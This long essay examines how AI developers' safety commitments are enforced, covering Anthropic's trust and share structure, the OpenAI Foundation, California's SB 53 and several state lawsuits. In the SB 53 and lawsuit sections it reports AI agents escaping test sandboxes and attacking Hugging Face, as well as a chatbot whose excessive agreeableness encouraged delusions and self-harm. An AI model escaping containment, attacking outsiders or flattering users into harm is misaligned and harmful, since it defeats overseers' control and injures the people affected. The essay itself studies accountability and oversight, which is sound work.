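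OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a kept promise. Its framework required sufficient safeguards before the release of a highly capable model, and OpenAI held this one back. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders could not have shown that the framework required this decision. If OpenAI had released the model with a reassuring report, they might never have learned of the test results.

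Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The pauses of 2026 show some willingness. But a developer that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders who think it resumed too soon can't accuse it of breaking a promise.

Anthropic may yet write a new rule. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in the same month as the delayed training. Because the framework is a roadmap goal, Anthropic has not firmly committed to producing it.

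## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic's board decides whether to keep, weaken or restore the company's safety commitments, and a trust elects most of that board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to look after humanity's long-term interests. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation has a similar role. Both arrangements are meant to give the public a representative with power inside the company. The governments that accepted the White House and Seoul pledges never had that kind of power.

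### What a public benefit corporation must do

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. The charter defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

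A duty to balance gives directors wide discretion. Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost $5 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe by an amount nobody can measure. The directors could reasonably delay the model or release it. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, they have done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. The law therefore protects a board that gives up profit for safety, but it doesn't require a board to do so.

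Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on an exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it much easier to qualify. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) puts the value of the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83. At that price, a 2% stake would have been worth about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares.

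A campaign group with one rich supporter could afford that. It would then have to show that no sensible person could have approved the decision, which is difficult in a field where experts disagree so much. Someone who owned no shares could not bring this kind of claim, even if a misused model had injured them. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it owes that report to its stockholders.

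### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics and, over time, give them the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people who can appoint directors and remove those they have appointed.

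Four people held seats in late October 2026, and the fifth seat was vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
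- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. The trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", as thezvi puts it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This matters if they have to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, because they will need someone to explain the evidence, and Anthropic's own staff know it best. It matters less for choosing sensible directors, which is most of what they do.

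The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three trust-elected directors in early October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

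By leaving the seat vacant for five months, the trustees temporarily gave up their guaranteed majority. The trust's four directors can outvote the other three on a full board, but with one of the four missing, the vote could split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. There may be further rules, but loops complained in October that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a related voting agreement, and thought the listing might lead to their publication.

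It was also unclear for a long time who could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use to terminate the arrangement. Somebody should be able to remove trustees who have become lazy or eccentric, but this power belonged to the people whose financial interests the trust was supposed to resist.

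The trustees had only an advisory role when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and there seems to be no public record of what they advised. Outsiders can't tell whether they examined Anthropic's argument about competitors and found it sound, or barely discussed it. If they had objected strongly, they could have replaced the directors they had chosen. That would have been a drastic response to a change in one policy, and there is no sign that they considered it.

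### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders got very little control, because Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
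| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
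| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

A majority of the seven co-founders directs the votes of the single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. When they do reach one, they could outvote public shareholders even if those shareholders were unanimous. Anthropic also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, so investors would have little basis for claiming they expected profit to come first.

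The co-founders have much more money at stake than the trustees. According to Lichtenberg, each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. They won't lose control by doing so, because the Class F share keeps its votes however many other shares they give away.

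The co-founders cannot elect the trust's directors, and the trust has no vote on most other stockholder questions. But thezvi reads the filing as allowing the co-founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees get their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the power to overrule the trust now lies largely with insiders. They may care more about safety than investors do, but they are also the people the trust would have to restrain if Anthropic were about to break a promise.

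Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The trustees' position should strengthen as founders leave. If fewer than three founders remain, for 90 consecutive days, in the company that holds the Class F share, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's share has no expiry date. But the founders could stay for decades, and the most important safety decisions may come much sooner.

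Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in more, so it could afford a short pause. During a pause of several years, it might have to ask investors for more money, and their opinion would then matter a lot.

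Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The share structure makes this promise easier to keep. But it would be hard to show that he had broken it, because he didn't say what evidence of safety would be enough.

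### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a business, controlled by the non-profit, to raise money. In October 2025, it turned that business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors. It also received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion, which it can use to fund charitable work.

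That stake gives the foundation a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees don't have. If a delayed launch lowers OpenAI's value, the foundation has less to spend on medical research. Its directors could therefore sincerely believe that a profitable but risky release serves humanity.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring. They negotiated conditions first. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out the main ones in her statement of no objection:

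- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend the latter's meetings and receives the information its directors get.
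- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance. In the earlier example, OpenAI Group's directors could not count the $5 billion as a reason to release the model. They might still count some of it indirectly, by arguing that the money would pay for safety research and so serve the mission.

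The attorneys general could object before the restructuring took effect, so their role was close to what Grant and Keohane call a check. Voters elect both officials, so they also fit the representative model better than anyone inside either company. However, Delaware has only about a million inhabitants, and neither office exists mainly to follow AI developers' safety tests. The conditions may not be permanent. A critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

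### One breach in two companies

Suppose a developer's safety framework forbids it to release its new model until skilled testers have failed to defeat the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. On Thursday, the testers defeat the filter. On Friday, a competitor launches a similar model, and the developer's chief executive decides to launch on Monday anyway.

At Anthropic, the staff who ran the tests would know of the breach first. Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, might hear next. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Those actions may not include an ordinary release to customers, so the trustees might learn of the breach from a director, an employee or the news.

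NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, because they act by choosing directors. The four directors they chose could order the company to withdraw the model, and replace the chief executive if he refused. If those directors hesitated, the trustees could remove them, but finding replacements would probably take much longer than a weekend. If thezvi is right, the founders could also seek enough employee support to overrule the trust. Public shareholders could sell their shares, and a large enough group could sue, but they could not vote the decision down.

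At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could halt the launch on its own if it heard about the test in time. The chair's right to attend board meetings wouldn't help if the board didn't meet that weekend, so much would depend on whether staff sent him the results directly. If OpenAI Group's directors ignored the committee, the foundation could remove them. But the two boards had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring. If they still overlapped heavily, the foundation's directors might have to punish a breach they had allowed themselves. The attorneys general might step in later if someone told them about the breach.

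On paper, OpenAI's foundation is better able to stop a release quickly, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the people they would have to judge. Either body could have the legal authority to act and still be forced by the company's employees to back down, as OpenAI's non-profit board was after it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees at both companies own shares, and those at Anthropic can now check the price of theirs every day.

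A precise safety framework might help trustees, who would have a much easier case to make if they could point to a written rule and a failed test. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid, and it never gave its employees a convincing example.

### Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding mission

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million, which he said was for non-profit research, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Trial To Sam Altman*, and he accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages, remove Altman and reverse the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026, a nine-person jury in California unanimously rejected the suit after less than two hours. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury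 Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the verdict was advisory and that the judge accepted it immediately.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He sued in 2024, and the time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier. Musk announced that he would appeal.

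Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable, since memories fade and people need to know that old disputes are over, but they work better for a sudden breach than for a gradual change. A donor who sees the first sign of commercial ambition has little to complain about yet, and by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue. A broad mission statement makes this worse because it doesn't specify what would count as a breach. If OpenAI had promised never to let its business raise more than, say, $1 billion from investors, a donor would have known when to sue.

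Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival can help hold a developer accountable, since it has the money to sue and a strong incentive to look for breaches. But it has as much reason to sue over a harmless breach as over a dangerous one. The verdict leaves open whether an attorney general, or a plaintiff who sued sooner, could hold a developer to its founding mission.

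### Trustees whom the public did not choose

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors act for humanity, but by the standard of the representative model they are poor representatives. The people they act for did not choose them, cannot remove them and hear little from them. In both bodies, existing members choose the new ones. All four of Anthropic's trustees have held senior posts at American institutions, although most of the people they act for live outside the United States.

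Their defenders can reply that their independence from both investors and voters is deliberate, and that judges are independent for similar reasons. Investors may want a release too early, and so may a government. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) recalls that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute in which Amodei had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the government had been able to replace the trustees, it would have had another way to pressure the company. Future generations also have a large interest in these decisions but cannot vote.

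This defence doesn't justify exempting the trustees from public scrutiny. Politicians made the Federal Reserve, which Bernanke used to chair, independent partly because they would be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. But the president nominates its chairman, the Senate has to confirm him, and he testifies to Congress twice a year. The Federal Reserve also publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings within weeks. Anthropic's trustees have similar independence from voters but don't have to explain themselves in public. They could publish a yearly account of their advice on the safety policy, and of whether the board followed it, and remain just as independent.

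Meta's Oversight Board already does something like this. It reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and users can appeal to it. One of its founding members explains in Just Security that its decisions on individual cases bind Meta. Its broader recommendations don't, but the board tracks and publishes how Meta responds to them. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The founding member contrasts the board with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. That makes it hard to know, for example, what part the committee played in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

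The board's method would have to change to suit AI releases. Meta once removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and restored it after the board overruled the decision. Restoring a video undoes most of the damage, but a developer can't take back advice a model has already given to someone building a weapon. An equivalent board for AI would therefore have to examine models before release, including test results that developers prefer to keep private. It would also need money that no single developer could cut off, and the founding member suggests an industry-wide fund.

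## California's safety law and the legal claims against OpenAI

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework has also broken the law in California. Even if Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's foundation overlook a breach, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue the company. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under older laws, including one against unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the new law, he could accuse OpenAI of not following its framework, failing to publish required reports, or making false statements about catastrophic risk. The older law on business practices covers misleading claims about safety more generally, so he could win under it even if OpenAI had kept all its promises.

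### What SB 53 requires

The new law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the most advanced models).

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

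Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and the dangers of using models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and could probably meet the requirement on outside assessments by writing that it uses them when it thinks they would help.

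The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

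A developer may amend its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish both on 1 July. Bonta could argue that the published version still applied in the meantime, but the statute doesn't settle the point. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect.

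SB 53 sets a deadline, which the White House pledges lacked. A large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework before or when it releases a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late by this standard. The rule may not apply to an experimental release, however, because it exempts models that a company makes available mainly to develop or evaluate them.

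The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its framework can still break the law.

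Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law protects some employees who report dangers to him, so he may learn of a breach from inside the company. But someone injured by a model cannot use SB 53 to make the developer follow its framework.

### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect less than six weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said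 OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had explained this in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may have meant this originally, but it published the explanation with the model, so nobody outside the company could question it before the release.

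In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said in the framework that it would assess each new model in four categories and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

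The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Those three alleged violations seem to be the three releases after May, and the one the group had alleged earlier would be a fourth.

| Release | Framework | Alleged breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Preparedness Framework | Released without the required safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | Frontier Governance Framework | No tier in any category |
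| GPT-5.6, July | Frontier Governance Framework | No tier in any category |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Frontier Governance Framework | No tier in any category |

OpenAI's system cards, its published reports on each model's abilities and safety tests, do contain assessments under the Preparedness Framework. But a comparison with that framework's April 2025 categories shows that the two frameworks only partly overlap.

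| Category in the Frontier Governance Framework | Tier in the GPT-5.6 and Astra system cards | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | None | Cybersecurity, in which OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None | Biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 |
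| Loss of control | None | None, according to the Midas Project, though a category for AI self-improvement covers a related danger |

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explained how this work fitted particular regulations. On this view, the newer framework is a guide for regulators, and an assessment under the Preparedness Framework meets the requirements of both.

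This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks. OpenAI clearly assessed what Astra could do, and another label would add little for readers who know that OpenAI gave the model its highest rating. The defence is much weaker for loss of control. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but the older framework has no category for it. Two months before the Astra release, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

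OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, perhaps in a confidential report to European regulators. In that case, it might have followed its framework but failed to publish the results. If it never assigned them, it would be hard to say that it had followed the framework. OpenAI has better answers on some details, as it could argue that the June preview was mainly a way to evaluate GPT-5.6, and that SB 53's duty to publish assessments doesn't cover manipulation that falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

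### What the attorney general has done

In February, Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not say whether it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Its response was firmer after the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in a formal investigation that had begun in September. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

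The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing created a public nuisance by interfering with rights shared by a considerable number of people. Neither claim seeks penalties under SB 53. But a prosecutor can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

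The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, environments designed to keep them away from the internet. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

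Some of these facts might have been hard to use under SB 53. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into a database without hurting anyone. The reports that companies file are exempt from the state's public records law.

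OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI identified these incidents itself, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders. Bonta also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so even a prosecutor has struggled to find out what happened.

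OpenAI may not know the full answer. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that by the end of September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was searching about 50 petabytes of data. It expected the work to take months. Its spokesperson said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI company had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's assurances were true.

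### A million dollars beside OpenAI's revenue

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annual revenue run rate had passed $40 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, about every 13 minutes. Infobae reports that OpenAI's search for past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, or more than the maximum penalty every two days.

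The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Three releases without risk tiers might count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. If each missing tier were a separate violation, there would be 12, and the maximum would be $12 million, which OpenAI would earn in under three hours.

A small penalty can be enough when a promise is easy to keep. If OpenAI has already done the assessments, adding four tiers to a system card would take very little work. But if keeping a promise delayed a model by a week and cost OpenAI just 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose almost $8 million. A single penalty of $1 million wouldn't make the delay worthwhile, even if Bonta were certain to find out and win.

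A court's finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt OpenAI more than the fine, especially as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. But that harm would again depend on how customers and investors react, which is uncertain.

The penalties that Bonta is seeking under the Unfair Competition Law look even smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. But it might instead count each time OpenAI misled someone as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted many thousands of misleading communications separately. If a million Californians had seen a false assurance from OpenAI and each viewing counted, the maximum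 would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 basically asks a developer to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and not violate it or lie about it. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague plans. If OpenAI commits to assigning every model a tier in each of four categories, anyone can check a model's system card to see whether it did, but almost nothing it does would clearly breach a commitment to take appropriate steps to manage risk.

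However, the fine gives developers only a weak incentive to word their commitments vaguely. Suppose that precise wording raises the chance of a successful case over some breach from 10% to 90%. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost rises by $800,000, or less than 11 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A developer that values a reputation for clear promises might accept that cost. Bad publicity and larger claims for deception are greater threats, and vague wording makes those easier to avoid too.

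Developers have both strengthened and weakened their safety frameworks since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI based part of its defence on an ambiguity in its framework, but it had written that framework before the law existed. Anthropic turned several firm commitments into "public goals" less than eight weeks after the law took effect. But it cited competition as the reason, and in 2024 it had already given itself permission to lower its safeguards, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

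On the other hand, the Frontier Governance Framework is quite specific. A company that only wanted to avoid liability would hardly have promised 12 ratings for every three models and then left them all out. The Future of Life Institute also found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. SB 53's list of topics probably forced some of them to address subjects they would rather have avoided.

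Developers may respond by putting their minimum duties in a legal document and their ambitions in a voluntary one, instead of making their promises vaguer. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI now also has one document for regulators and another that it calls the foundation of its safety work. SB 53's ban on false statements covers both kinds of document because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the law requires developers to comply only with the legal framework.

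A few documents can't show how much of this the law caused. Researchers could test the law's effect by counting the duties that an outsider could verify in each developer's frameworks from before and after September 2025. They would also need to include developers that the law doesn't cover, because competition has been pushing companies to loosen their promises at the same time.

### New York and the European Union

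New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same weakness. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could not have escaped that duty by rewording their frameworks, though courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which lets developers write most of their own rules.

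The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves less room for vague wording. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks whether or not they sign. Signatories must cover four kinds of risk, the same four that OpenAI used in its Frontier Governance Framework. They must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and explain which risks they would accept.

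Developers still decide where each tier begins. But European officials can find a framework inadequate, while Bonta would mainly ask whether the developer had followed it. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.2 billion, which gives it a much better reason to answer the Commission's questions. It's too early to tell how strict the Commission will be, because it could not impose these fines until August 2026.

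OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a suitable federal agency. Legislators allowed a much narrower exception. A developer may follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's only if a state office finds the federal rules at least as strict.

### Suits over misleading safety claims

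Consumer protection law can apply to a developer that has no safety framework. State laws differ, but an attorney general usually has to show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead ordinary consumers about a matter important to them. The state generally doesn't have to prove that the company broke a promise, and often doesn't have to prove that it intended to deceive anyone.

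If a developer says that it tests its models in a sealed environment when they have been reaching the internet for weeks, it has made a false statement about its current practice, even though it has promised nothing about the future. If it says only that it cares deeply about safety, a court may dismiss the statement as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Consumer law therefore also gives developers a reason to be vague. But a company that describes its safeguards in glowing terms and leaves out a known failure risks a claim that it told a half-truth.

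On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that each filed in their own state's courts, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

These suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while designing it to be so agreeable that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that several complaints accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe for children under 13. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections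 for different ages, including parental controls.

Customers are in a much better legal position than people exposed to a catastrophe. A parent may have read OpenAI's assurances before letting a child use ChatGPT, and the state can compare those assurances with what the child saw. It is harder to show that an ordinary customer chose ChatGPT because of what OpenAI said about its sandboxes. Bonta may have less trouble with this because California law lets him act against a statement likely to deceive the public without showing that any particular person relied on it. But his suit is still an early test of whether consumer law covers assurances about a developer's internal safety work.

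Some states have also brought OpenAI's founding mission into their cases. Arizona argues that the company let commercial priorities overshadow safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that Texas, which sued later in October, contrasts OpenAI's non-profit origins with its commercial expansion. Musk lost his case over the mission because he sued too late. The states don't have to prove that OpenAI betrayed its mission, since they can use it as background to more specific claims about the product.

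The states want much more than corrected advertisements, including a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida, which had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, asked for a temporary order against further work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A court that finds a company's claims misleading would normally order the company to stop making them. The states also allege public nuisance, which could support broader orders, but judges may be reluctant to decide how a company should do its research.

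A private plaintiff has asked a court to enforce OpenAI's promises more directly. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a suit, focused on Hawaii, that seeks to make the company restore its commitment of "20 percent of resources" to safety research. OpenAI's commitment covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a limit that the plaintiff leaves out, as did the senators who wrote to the company in 2024. A judge would have to decide whether a public announcement created any duty to the plaintiff before deciding how much computing power OpenAI owed.

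### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. An official confirmed to Reuters around the end of September that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, citing Reuters, describes it as the first formal US enforcement action to examine AI agents that exceed their limits. The FTC has not publicly accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

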